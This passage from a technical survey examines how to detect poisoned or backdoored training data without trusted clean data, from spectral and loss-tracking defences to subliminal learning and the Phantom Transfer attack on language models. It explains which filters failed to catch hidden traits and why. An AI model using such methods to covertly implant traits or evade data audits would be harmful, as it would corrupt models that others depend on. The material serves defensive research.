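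Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, add that the 2020 method needs impractically large datasets, because it discards only sources that are certain to be corrupted. Their filter needs no threshold. With ten sources, it finds each one's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour and keeps the six sources with the smallest values. The distance combines discrepancy with two measures related to fairness between groups of people. With the label gaps above, the filter would keep A, B, C, D, F and G. It would drop E, an honest supplier, because E's share is the most extreme among the honest suppliers. The filter normally discards nearly half of the sources even when all of them are clean, so a discarded source is not evidence of an attack.

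### Recovering the clean distribution from batches

Sometimes the defender wants to learn the clean distribution itself, for instance as a reference for other data. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of using messages from millions of phone users to estimate which word people type next, when some users may be trying to sabotage the result. Each user supplies a batch of m examples. Honest users' distributions may differ slightly, but each is within η of the target in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

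With enough batches, the best possible L1 error is, up to a constant factor,

η + c/√m

Without the batch structure, the worst-case error is at least c, which is 0.1 if 10% of batches are corrupted. Ignoring constants and assuming η is zero, batches of 100 examples reduce the error to 0.01, and batches of 10,000 reduce it to 0.001. Once half of the batches are corrupted, the task is impossible because there is no way to tell which distribution is real and which is the attacker's.

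*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) illustrates the gain from comparing batches with an example of three large batches, one of them corrupted. The defender averages the two batches closest to each other. If a word's shares in the three batches are 10.2%, 9.7% and 16%, the defender averages the first two and gets 9.95%. A corrupted batch can be in the closest pair only if it is close to an honest batch, in which case it does little harm.

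Like total variation, the overall L1 distance between two clean batches can be close to its maximum when there are many more categories than examples. Jain and Orlitsky instead compare batches on one set of categories at a time. For each set, they calculate the share of each batch's examples that fall in it, then find the median share across batches. A batch scores zero if its share differs from the median by no more than chance would explain. Otherwise, its score is the square of the difference. When the batches' total score for some set is too high, they delete batches at random, favouring those with high scores. Under the conditions of their proof, each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being corrupted.

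The main algorithm by Qiao and Valiant checks every possible set of categories, about a billion for 30 categories, and its guarantee requires fewer than one batch in 900 to be corrupted. The newer algorithm avoids checking every set and has a guarantee for up to 40% corruption. In simulations with up to 49% corruption, it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the corrupted batches. Its guarantee is weak for moderately sized batches because the error bound includes a factor of 100. With 10% corruption and 10,000 examples per batch, the guarantee limits the L1 error to about 0.15, while averaging all the batches has an error of at most about 0.2.

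### Ranking sellers of data

Buyers in data markets often see only a small sample from each vendor. *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ranks vendors by how close their data is to an unknown true distribution, P0. It uses the same mixture model as for a poisoned dataset, except that each vendor i has its own contamination rate γ_i, which may include innocent contamination, and its own contaminating distribution Q_i, which can be anything. A vendor's value is minus the MMD between its distribution and P0, which equals −γ_i·MMD(P0, Q_i).

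Since P0 is unknown, the method pools an equal amount of data from each vendor and uses the pool as the reference. Like each vendor's data, the pool is a mixture of clean and contaminated data, and its contamination rate is the average of the vendors' rates. Replacing P0 with the pool changes each vendor's MMD value by at most the MMD between the pool and P0.

If ten vendors supply equal amounts of data and three of them have the same poison in 5% of theirs, the pooled data is 1.5% poison. Each honest vendor's distance from the pool is 1.5% of the distance between clean data and pure poison, and each corrupted vendor's is 3.5%, so ranking vendors by their distance from the pool correctly places the corrupted ones farthest away. If six vendors are corrupted, the pool is 3% poison. The ranking is then reversed, because the honest vendors are at 3% and the corrupted ones at 2%.

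Unequal poisoning rates can cause mistakes even when most vendors are honest. If H and I have 6% poison and J has 1.5%, the pool has 1.35%, and J ranks as the best vendor because its rate is closest to the pool's.

The guarantee for comparing two vendors is even stricter, requiring their estimated values to differ by more than a margin that includes twice the pool's distance from P0. If all corrupted vendors have the same poison at the same rate, it follows that this condition can be met only when they make up less than a quarter of the total, even with unlimited data.

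Xu and colleagues tested how well the estimated values correlate with the performance of models trained on each vendor's data. Replacing a trusted reference with the pool weakened the correlation in all four of these tests:

| Data | Trusted reference | Pooled reference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, contaminated with CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Network intrusion records | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| House prices | 0.90 | 0.77 |
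| Incomes | 0.84 | 0.77 |

A rival method that values data by its effect on a model's accuracy for each class went from 0.89 to −0.87 on the CIFAR images, nearly reversing the ranking. The tests used a second ordinary dataset as the contamination and measured performance on clean test data, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a backdoor.

Similar comparisons can help decide how much to pay each source for its data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) bases rewards on a two-sample test related to the KS test. It reports that an earlier scheme, which compares only means, fails when the data isn't normally distributed.

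### What has to be true of the sources

Comparing sources without trusted data requires an honest majority made up of independent parties. An attacker who can register as twenty suppliers may easily gain a majority. An honest majority is necessary even if the corrupted suppliers don't cooperate. If six of the ten suppliers each used a different poison, each of the four honest ones would have only three close neighbours, and the defender would reject all ten.

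Comparing sources also works only if some contain more poison than others. If all ten suppliers collect text from the same web pages, an attacker who edits those pages poisons every supplier's data equally, and the distances between the datasets stay no larger than chance would produce. Datasets generated by the same model can likewise share that model's hidden traits.

Finally, the method works only if honest sources resemble one another. Suppose the seven honest suppliers work in different regions, and their shares of "speed limit" labels are 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13%. With H, I and J as before and a threshold of 2 points, only the supplier at 13% has five close neighbours, and three of those are corrupted. Raising the threshold to 5 points keeps all seven honest suppliers but also all three corrupted ones.

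FLEA's theoretical guarantee has the same weakness, because its error grows in proportion to the largest total variation distance between an honest source and the target distribution. The guarantee also requires this distance to be less than one-eighteenth of the smaller group's share of the population. That share is at most half, so the distance must be below 2.8%. Legitimate differences between regions could easily be larger.

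### Evidence from federated learning

Much of the evidence on dissimilar sources comes from federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. The server compares these updates instead of the data. An attacker may be able to send any update, which gives them more power than poisoning data would.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, study how many malicious participants such a system can tolerate. They look at gradients, which show how each participant's data would change the model. They assume that the average squared difference between an honest participant's gradient and the honest mean is at most

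G² + B²·(length of the mean gradient)²

No algorithm can guarantee a useful result if the malicious share of participants is 1/(2 + B²) or more. This threshold is a half when B is 0, a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. The proof divides the participants into three groups and compares the case where the first group is malicious with the case where the last group is. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it can't determine which group to ignore.

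They also trained a classifier on MNIST digits with ten honest participants, each of whom had images of only one digit. All four methods they tested for combining the updates failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious.

Other recent experiments mostly had similar results. *FedBAP* (2025) reports that most of the backdoor defences it compared on CIFAR-10 became much less effective as participants' data diverged. In experiments for *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), defences based on the updates misclassified legitimate updates as malicious, and this lowered the model's accuracy. *FedGuard* (2025) describes the same weakness in defences that have trusted data. All three papers propose a competing defence, which is a reason to emphasise the failures of others.

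*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found that differences between participants' data generally made attacks more effective, but not necessarily when the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. This is probably because the attacker's participants also had unbalanced data, which made their updates uneven and easier to exclude.

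*GShield* (2025) groups similar updates and models what benign ones look like. It reports reliable detection without clean data, even when participants' data differ. The limit proved by Allouah and colleagues still applies, because with enough malicious participants, the benign group can't be identified from the updates alone. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, advises caution about removing participants whose data differ, since honest changes can look like attacks. It suggests that the server may need a trusted signal, such as a separate validation set, when the differences are large.

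## Can a single dataset be tested against itself?

A defender with no reference dataset and no separate sources to compare can still search the dataset for signs of poison, such as a small group of examples that differs from the rest. But a harmless feature of the data can look exactly like an attack, so each method needs an assumption about clean data or poison to replace the reference.

### Estimating what is normal from poisoned data

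A simple defence is to discard outliers before training, assuming that each poisoned example lies far from the clean ones. To do this, the defender has to estimate the centre of the clean data, and poison can shift that estimate.

Suppose 90% of a dataset consists of numbers from the standard normal distribution, and the attacker sets the other 10% to 100. The whole dataset then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of just over 30. The poison is 90 above the mean, just under three standard deviations, so a rule that discards anything beyond three standard deviations keeps all of it. The rule would also keep poison at 1,000, because the mean and standard deviation would grow too. Statisticians call this masking. The median is much harder to shift, and in this example it moves only from 0 to 0.14.

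In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured how much a shift in the estimated centre of each class can hurt a classifier. They compared an "oracle" defender, who knows the true centre (the average) of each class, with one who estimates the centres from the poisoned data. Both discard examples that are too far from the centre of their class, measured directly and also along the line joining the two centres. The attacker adds examples to raise the classifier's overall error rate.

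| Dataset | Poison added, as a share of the clean data | Error without poison | Error, true centres known | Error, centres estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

Adding 30% to the clean data gives a poisoning rate γ of 23%. The 4% figure is the highest error that any tested attack caused. Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated approximate upper limits on the error that any possible attack could cause against the oracle defender, which were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish.

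The defender with estimated centres did so much worse on the digits because the poison moved one of the centres. This rotated the line along which the defence measured distance, letting through examples far outside the original limits. Smaller attacks couldn't do this, and both image datasets remained safe even with estimated centres when the added poison was at most 5% of the clean data.

On the film reviews, even the oracle failed. The classifier's input records only which of 89,527 words a review contains, and most of those words have nothing to do with whether the review is positive. The attacker can therefore choose from many harmful examples within the permitted distance. This makes knowing the centre of the clean data much less useful than knowing the whole clean distribution P0.

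Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of discarding outliers. Two use distance from the class centres, as above. The other three use an example's distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss under a model trained on all the data, and how poorly the main directions of variation describe it. With such defences in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

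The attackers in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, which gave them large advantages. Still, none of the older attacks tested got past the defences, so a defender who tested only against those would have been falsely reassured. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal.

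### Searching for a direction

Poison that shifts an average also increases the variance. If a group makes up a share γ of the data and shifts the average by s, its average must be s/γ from the clean data's average. This adds (1 − γ)s²/γ to the variance in that direction. For example, if 5% of the data shifts the average by half a standard deviation, it adds 4.75 to a variance of 1. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes this link as crucial to recent methods for estimating averages from contaminated data.

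Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the link to look for backdoors:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the embeddings of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these embeddings vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
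5. Discard the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method assumes that training separates poisoned examples from clean ones in the embeddings. This is plausible for a backdoor because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so amplifying it helps the network fit the poisoned examples. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the pixels instead of the embeddings, the signal was too weak to detect.

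Let γ now be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean embedding and the average poisoned one. If Σ0 and Σb are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned embeddings, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − γ)Σ0 + γΣb + γ(1 − γ)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds γ(1 − γ)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If this is large enough, the top singular vector points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this works if

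‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/γ

where σ² is at least as large as the variance of the clean or poisoned embeddings in any direction. Some cut-off then exists that fewer than a fraction γ of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a fraction γ of the poisoned ones fall below. In the road-sign dataset, 500 stop signs labelled "speed limit" make up about 9% of the photographs with that label, so a gap of about 8σ is enough. With 50 stop signs, the gap has to be about 25σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers made no effort to find the smallest constant.

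They tested eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, adding either 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 experiments and left 57 of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, the attacker's success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. When they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the natural variation, the method left at most six poisoned images.

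The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and the method discards 1.5 times that number from every class. If the guess is 250, it discards 3,750 images across CIFAR-10's ten classes. If only one class is poisoned, and it contains 250 poisoned images, at least 3,500 of the discarded images are clean. The method discards the same number from a clean dataset, so the discarded images are not evidence of an attack.

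The singular values themselves might provide some evidence of poisoning. In two clean classes, the largest was 7% and 14% above the second largest. After the researchers added poison, the gaps grew to 34% and 83%. But two examples are too few to tell how often a clean class has a gap that large.

### Allowing for natural variation

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean embeddings have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of the examples are poison that lies 8 units away along B. The poison adds only 3 to the variance along B, bringing it to 4, so the method from *Spectral Signatures* would score examples along A, where the poison looks normal.

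A defender who knew the clean covariance could first whiten the data, rescaling each direction so that clean data have a variance of 1. The dataset's variance would then be 1 along A and 4 along B, so B would stand out. But if the defender estimates the covariance from the poisoned data in the ordinary way, rescaling gives both directions a variance of exactly 1, which hides the poison again.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, so that a small group of examples can't change the estimate much. The theory assumes that clean embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution, and it requires on the order of d²/γ² examples, where d is the number of embedding dimensions and γ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 7 billion examples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images,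 so SPECTRE keeps only up to about 100 main directions of variation before estimating the covariance.

After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions where the variance is still unusually high. The experiments below show how many poisoned images it removed with and without the robust estimate.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary covariance | Removed with robust covariance |
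|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coloured pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

In another comparison, a single-pixel backdoor with 125 poisoned images succeeded 63% of the time. The earlier spectral method raised the success rate to 83% because it discarded clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. SPECTRE reduced the rate to zero. With 500 poisoned images, both methods removed the backdoor almost completely.

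SPECTRE needs no clean data, although some later papers list it among the methods that do. It needs an estimate of the number of poisoned images, because it also discards 1.5 times that number. Unlike the earlier method, it selects the class with the highest average score as the attacked one. This choice was correct in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. But a clean dataset also has a class with the highest average score, so the choice alone doesn't show that there was an attack.

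Researchers still use spectral scores, for instance in federated learning (*SCRUB-FL* (2026)) and for models of computer code (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025)). *GradSentry* (2026) applies a related calculation to the data used to fine-tune language models.

### Poison that does not separate

The spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the embeddings, which is one of the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues say an attacker can violate. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* with two new attacks that change only the training data. They compared these with six older attacks on CIFAR-10, generally using 150 mislabelled poisoned images, or 0.3% of the dataset. They also ran the defences on a clean dataset. One defence, activation clustering,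 splits each class's embeddings into two groups and checks whether the groups are clearly separate.

| Defence | Poison found, six older attacks | Poison found, two new attacks | Share of a clean dataset discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% | 15% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 1.5% |

SPECTRE had stopped all the older attacks. Against the new ones, it lowered their success rates only from 77% to 69% and from 98% to 95%.

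These results show that a backdoor can succeed without forming a separate group that such defences can find. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean embeddings when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary, but a defender doesn't have those labels. The new attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, so these defences still limit how much poison an attacker can use.

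### Following each example through training

Later defences use other signs of poisoning. Telltale, by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, tracks how the loss on each example changes during training. It assumes that a network learns the backdoor as a separate task, so that the losses on poisoned examples fluctuate differently from those on clean ones.

Telltale records the loss on every example after each pass through the data and keeps only the losses from after training has levelled off. It compresses each series of losses with a small neural network, then applies a Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups examples with similar waves and treats the rest as possible poison. DBSCAN doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, which matters for clean datasets. When the researchers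 used an algorithm that always makes two groups, it wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

In tests with four standard triggers on CIFAR-10, Telltale detected at least 97% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It also worked on sound recordings, short texts and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. It detected 24 of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor attack. In one of the attacks by Qi and colleagues, it detected 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. However, that attack is designed to evade defences based on embeddings, and Gao and colleagues did not test one designed to evade Telltale.

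The study also ran three detectors on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, which few studies of poisoning do. Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620. In the Narcissus experiment, it flagged only about 330 images in total, of which 24 were poisoned. A defender who counted the flags would therefore have suspected the clean dataset more than the poisoned one.

ASSET, the detector by Pan and colleagues that uses a small clean base set, flagged 37% of the clean dataset but only 1.5% of the clean images in the Narcissus experiment. In two other experiments with poisoned data, its false positive rates were 25% and 38%. Gao and colleagues point out that ASSET assumes the dataset contains poison. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result still shows that a low false positive rate on one poisoned dataset may not carry over to a clean one.

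According to their abstract, Telltale's detection rate was at least 95.52% and its false positive rate at most 0.61% in all their evaluations. But the false positive rates of 1.24% and 2% given above exceed that limit, and the detection rate on one set of sound recordings was 94.65%, below the stated minimum.

Telltale's results also depend on the exact sequence of steps. In an experiment with a standard backdoor, removing the Fourier transform raised the share of clean images it wrongly flagged to 40% and lowered the share of poisoned images it found to 83%.

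### Estimating how a model would do on clean data

Another option is to construct a substitute for the missing clean data. *Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) develops DIVA, a method for dataset-level detection. DIVA estimates only the accuracy that a classifier would have on clean data, then compares it with the accuracy that the defender observes on the suspect dataset.

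When the kind of attack DIVA is meant to detect succeeds, the classifier fits the poisoned data well but does badly on clean data. Suppose it classifies 90% of the suspect examples correctly, and DIVA estimates that it would classify only 80% correctly on clean data. If the defender tolerates a gap of 5% of the observed accuracy, or 4.5 percentage points, the 10-point gap raises an alarm.

DIVA estimates a classifier's accuracy on clean test data from complexity measures, which describe how hard a dataset is to classify, for example by how much the classes overlap. The researchers start with other datasets for which clean test data exist. They poison some of these, add random labelling errors to others, train a classifier on each and record its accuracy on the clean test data. They then fit a simple regression model to predict that accuracy from the complexity measures. The defender needs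 no clean version of the suspect dataset, but has to assume that its complexity measures relate to accuracy in the same way as in the other datasets.

Chang and colleagues tested DIVA only on two-class problems, and only against label flipping and similar attacks that insert wrongly labelled examples. Using ten real datasets, they trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth. The AUC was 76% for the attack used in training and 78% for a new one. For a third attack it was only 60%, partly because that attack did not damage the classifier on half the datasets. DIVA's estimates of clean accuracy were typically off by 10 to 12 percentage points, more than twice the 4.5-point gap in the example above.

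The table below shows the results on artificial datasets, using a single alarm threshold set for datasets of normal difficulty. A dataset is "easy" if a standard classifier is at least 90% accurate on it, and "hard" if the classifier is less than 70% accurate.

| Difficulty | Clean datasets flagged | Flagged at 5% poison | Flagged at 20% poison | Flagged at 40% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 18% | 48% |
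| Normal | 2% | 10% | 62% | 72% |
| Hard | 28% | 48% | 80% | 88% |

DIVA works best when a lot of the data is poisoned. Its AUC on easy datasets was 94%, so it could do much better on them with a lower threshold, but the defender would have to know how difficult the dataset was before it was poisoned.

Accidental labelling errors also cause false alarms. In a separate test on unpoisoned artificial data, DIVA flagged 2% of the datasets when all the labels were correct, 28% when a fifth of the labels were wrong at random and 50% when two-fifths were. In the noisiest datasets, adding 5% poison raised the share flagged only from 50% to 52%.

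DIVA is also unsuited to backdoors, because they leave almost no gap between observed and clean accuracy.

### Simulating honest data

Sometimes the defender knows part of the process that produced the data and can use it to simulate honest data. In local differential privacy, for example, people add random noise to their answers before sending them, so that the organisation collecting the data never learns any individual's true answer. Because the organisation knows how the noise works, it can estimate the distribution of the true answers.

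A 2024 defence for this type of data collection simulates honest reports from that estimated distribution and uses the Wasserstein distance to compare them with the reports people actually sent. If everyone followed the rules, the two sets should differ only by chance. An attacker who sends made-up reports without applying the noise correctly may produce a pattern that no set of true answers could explain.

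Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each person's phone sends the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. Even if everyone's true answer is "yes", only about 75% of the reports will be "yes". If 80% of the reports are "yes", the closest honest simulation still gives about 75%. The Wasserstein distance between the reports and the simulation is about 0.05, more than ten times the standard deviation of the share of "yes" reports.

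The defence can't detect false reports that match some honest population, because the defender knows how the noise works but not what the true answers should be. If 20% of people would truthfully answer "yes", about 35% of honest reports are "yes". An attacker who raises this to 45% makes it look as if 40% of people would truthfully answer "yes". A simulation based on that estimate also produces 45%, so the distance is zero apart from chance variation.

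### Modelling each class as several groups

A defender can also try to model the clean and poisoned parts of a dataset together. One such defence models each class as a mixture of groups and looks for a group that consists of poison. For example, the photographs labelled "speed limit" might split into daytime photographs, night-time photographs and the attacker's stop signs.

Adding more groups always lets a model fit the data at least as well, so the defender needs a way to decide how many are justified. The defence uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

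BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of values the model has to estimate, N is the number of examples and L is the probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. In a class with 5,000 examples, a new group described by its size, mean and standard deviation adds three to k, so it lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1.5 × ln 5,000, or about 12.8.

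The method depends on the groups having roughly the shape that the model assumes, such as a bell curve. If clean data have a different shape, the model with the best BIC may include extra groups that have nothing to do with an attack. Even a group that fits well may contain only clean data, as the group of photographs taken at night does. The defender therefore needs other evidence of poison, for instance that the images in one group of "speed limit" photographs fit the "stop" class better. Such evidence could reveal mislabelled stop signs, but not clean-label poison, whose images belong to the class on their label.

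## Do such tests work on the text that trains language models?

No filter has yet reliably stopped training text from covertly passing traits to a model. But several recent tests have detected hidden traits by combining weak evidence from hundreds or thousands of examples. These successes were nearly always in datasets that researchers had built to carry a trait.

Text is hard to test partly because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model could write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens each. Under the impossibility theorem by Pichler and colleagues, a detector would need more than 10²⁴⁸ such answers to guarantee a 10% error rate against every attack the theorem covers. Nobody needs so broad a guarantee, but counting whole answers still won't work, because two samples of text have almost no answers in common. A defender has to compare summaries instead,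 such as word counts, embeddings, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text, and a hidden trait may not show up in any of these.

Clean text for comparison is also scarce, and in covert transfer every example can look ordinary by itself.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and trained a "student" model on the results. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers. They also proved that if both models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

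The effect is fragile, and Anthropic reports that students did not reliably pick up the preference from a teacher with a different base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass it to each other, probably because they share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights. It also finds that the trait can vanish when the student's standing instructions differ between training and use. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) finds that students copy the teacher's individual internal activations rather than anything broader about meaning. If so, reading the data is unlikely to reveal the trait.

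### What the filters caught and missed

Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues, uses a model with a hidden preference to write short answers to ordinary questions, then discards the answers that reveal the preference. Unlike most subliminal learning, it works between unrelated models. The targets of the preference in the main datasets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Every answer came from the biased model, so the poisoning rate was 100%. Attack success is the share of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite president, that the trained model answered with the target. It was close to zero after training on clean data.

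One filter removed answers containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The researchers tried it with two references. The first was Alpaca, a public collection of questions and answers. It supplied the questions, but its own answers had not been written to be brief. The second was a clean version of the poisoned dataset, which is about the best reference a defender could have.

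Two other filters used a language model to judge the answers. One judge was given no information about the attack and looked for suspicious themes, while the other was given both the method and the target. The researchers also had a different model paraphrase every answer, and tried four filters that look for outliers or distinct groups among embeddings, including the two spectral methods. The table gives the range over the four targets.

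| Defence | Poisoned answers flagged | Attack success afterwards (GPT-4.1 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10%, for comparison | – | 36–78% |
| Word frequency, Alpaca as reference | 4.1–5.1% | 36–84% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 34–84% |
| Judge without information | 0.1–1.2% | 34–74% |
| Judge told about the attack | 1.4–5.8% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 22–52% |
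| Activation clustering | – | 30–64% |
| Spectral signatures | – | 36–78% |
| SPECTRE | – | 36–82% |
| Isolation forest | – | 32–76% |

Neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. Switching to the ideal reference raised the word filter's detection rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Much of what the filter flagged was harmless, such as code formatting.

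The same kinds of filter do work on older attacks. When the poison contained a rare trigger word, the word filter and the uninformed judge both found every poisoned example. Versions of the filters with inside knowledge also found every example in a dataset of facts that gave a model the persona of Hitler. In a dataset about Israeli dishes, the informed judge found every poisoned example, while the word filter found none. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that encode information in innocent-looking answers. A judge given the codebook removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

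The experimental setup helps explain some of the failures against Phantom Transfer. The attacker had already used a judge to remove revealing answers, so few remained for later judges to detect. The embedding filters look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, but a dataset that is entirely poison has no such minority. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how those filters would perform on a dataset with 5% poison.

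Paraphrasing also reduced the attacks' success by more than the "marginal" amount that Draganov and colleagues describe. On GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the Reagan attack's success rate from 78% to 24%. On the larger GPT-4.1, it cut the Stalin attack's from 33% to 8%. The UK attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 52%, but with only 50 questions per model, a difference of that size could be chance.

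In tests with a single student model and target, the strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that for backdoors the number mattered instead of the share. If the pattern in these tests holds at larger scales, an attacker can't rely on a fixed number of poisoned answers as the dataset grows, and a defender with a good reference can detect the attack more easily.

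### Weak signals in many examples

Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison. It sorted answers into five classes, one for clean answers and one for each of the four targets, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They kept only the answers it labeled clean. The attack on GPT-4.1 mini then succeeded 34% of the time for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the UK, but 0% for Stalin.

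A classifier this weak is poor at filtering out poisoned answers, but it might still detect that a set of answers has been poisoned. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector flags 20% of clean answers and 30% of poisoned ones. It would flag an average of 80 out of 400 clean answers, with a standard deviation of 8, and an average of 120 out of 400 poisoned answers. Raising an alarm at 94 or more flags would give a false positive rate of about 5% and a power above 99%. But discarding the flagged answers would still leave about 280 of the 400 poisoned ones.

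The advantage shrinks quickly as the share of clean data grows. If one answer in ten is poisoned, the detector flags 21% of the dataset, and separating the poisoned dataset from a clean one by the same five standard deviations takes 40,000 answers.

The real classifier may differ from the one in the illustration. It would also average 30% if it recognised 70% of the pro-Stalin answers and only 20% of each of the other classes, and the result for Stalin suggests a pattern like this. In that case, pooling might reveal nothing about the other three targets. The defender would also need examples of the poison to train the classifier, and would have to know how often it flags clean answers of the same type.

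The word-frequency results contain a similar hint. With Alpaca as the reference, the filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and between 4.1% and 5.1% of the poisoned ones. If each dataset held 40,000 answers, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.13 percentage points. However, the poisoned datasets had also been through the attacker's filters, and a single clean dataset can't show how much clean datasets vary. Draganov and colleagues recommend "distribution-level audits", but they tested whether defences could remove the poison, not whether a dataset-level alarm could detect it.

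### Scoring a dataset for a suspected trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, provide a more principled way to add up weak signals. Let p be a question, r the answer in the dataset, and s an instruction that describes a trait, such as "You really love owls." Using some language model, one calculates

score(p, r) = ln Pr(r | s, p) − ln Pr(r | p)

The score is positive if the instruction makes the answer more probable. An answer that is 2% more probable with the instruction scores about 0.02, which is almost no evidence about that answer alone.

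The total score over a dataset can be much more informative. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of all the answers with the instruction to their probability without it. If this model wrote the answers either all with the instruction or all without it, no test can beat one based on this ratio. On average, the score is positive if the model had the instruction and negative if it didn't.

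The theory behind the score also explains how such data change a student. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that each question-and-answer pair and each instruction corresponds to a list of about 10,000 numbers, in such a way that

ln Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If ∅ stands for no instruction, the score is approximately ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩, which measures how far the pair points in the direction of the trait. In notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, Syla and Li (2026) explain that if training mostly shifts φ(∅), the model's default state, and leaves ψ unchanged, it shifts φ(∅) along the sum of all the training pairs. Thousands of pairs that each lean slightly towards owls can therefore move the model a long way. This is an unproven working hypothesis about training.

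Aden-Ali and colleagues used the score to select data instead of screening it. From a public preference dataset, which gives a better and a worse answer to each question, they kept the pairs for which an instruction most increased a model's preference for the better answer. Models trained on these pairs acquired the trait the instruction described, even when they came from a different model family than the scoring model. In one case, a model began to answer in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish.

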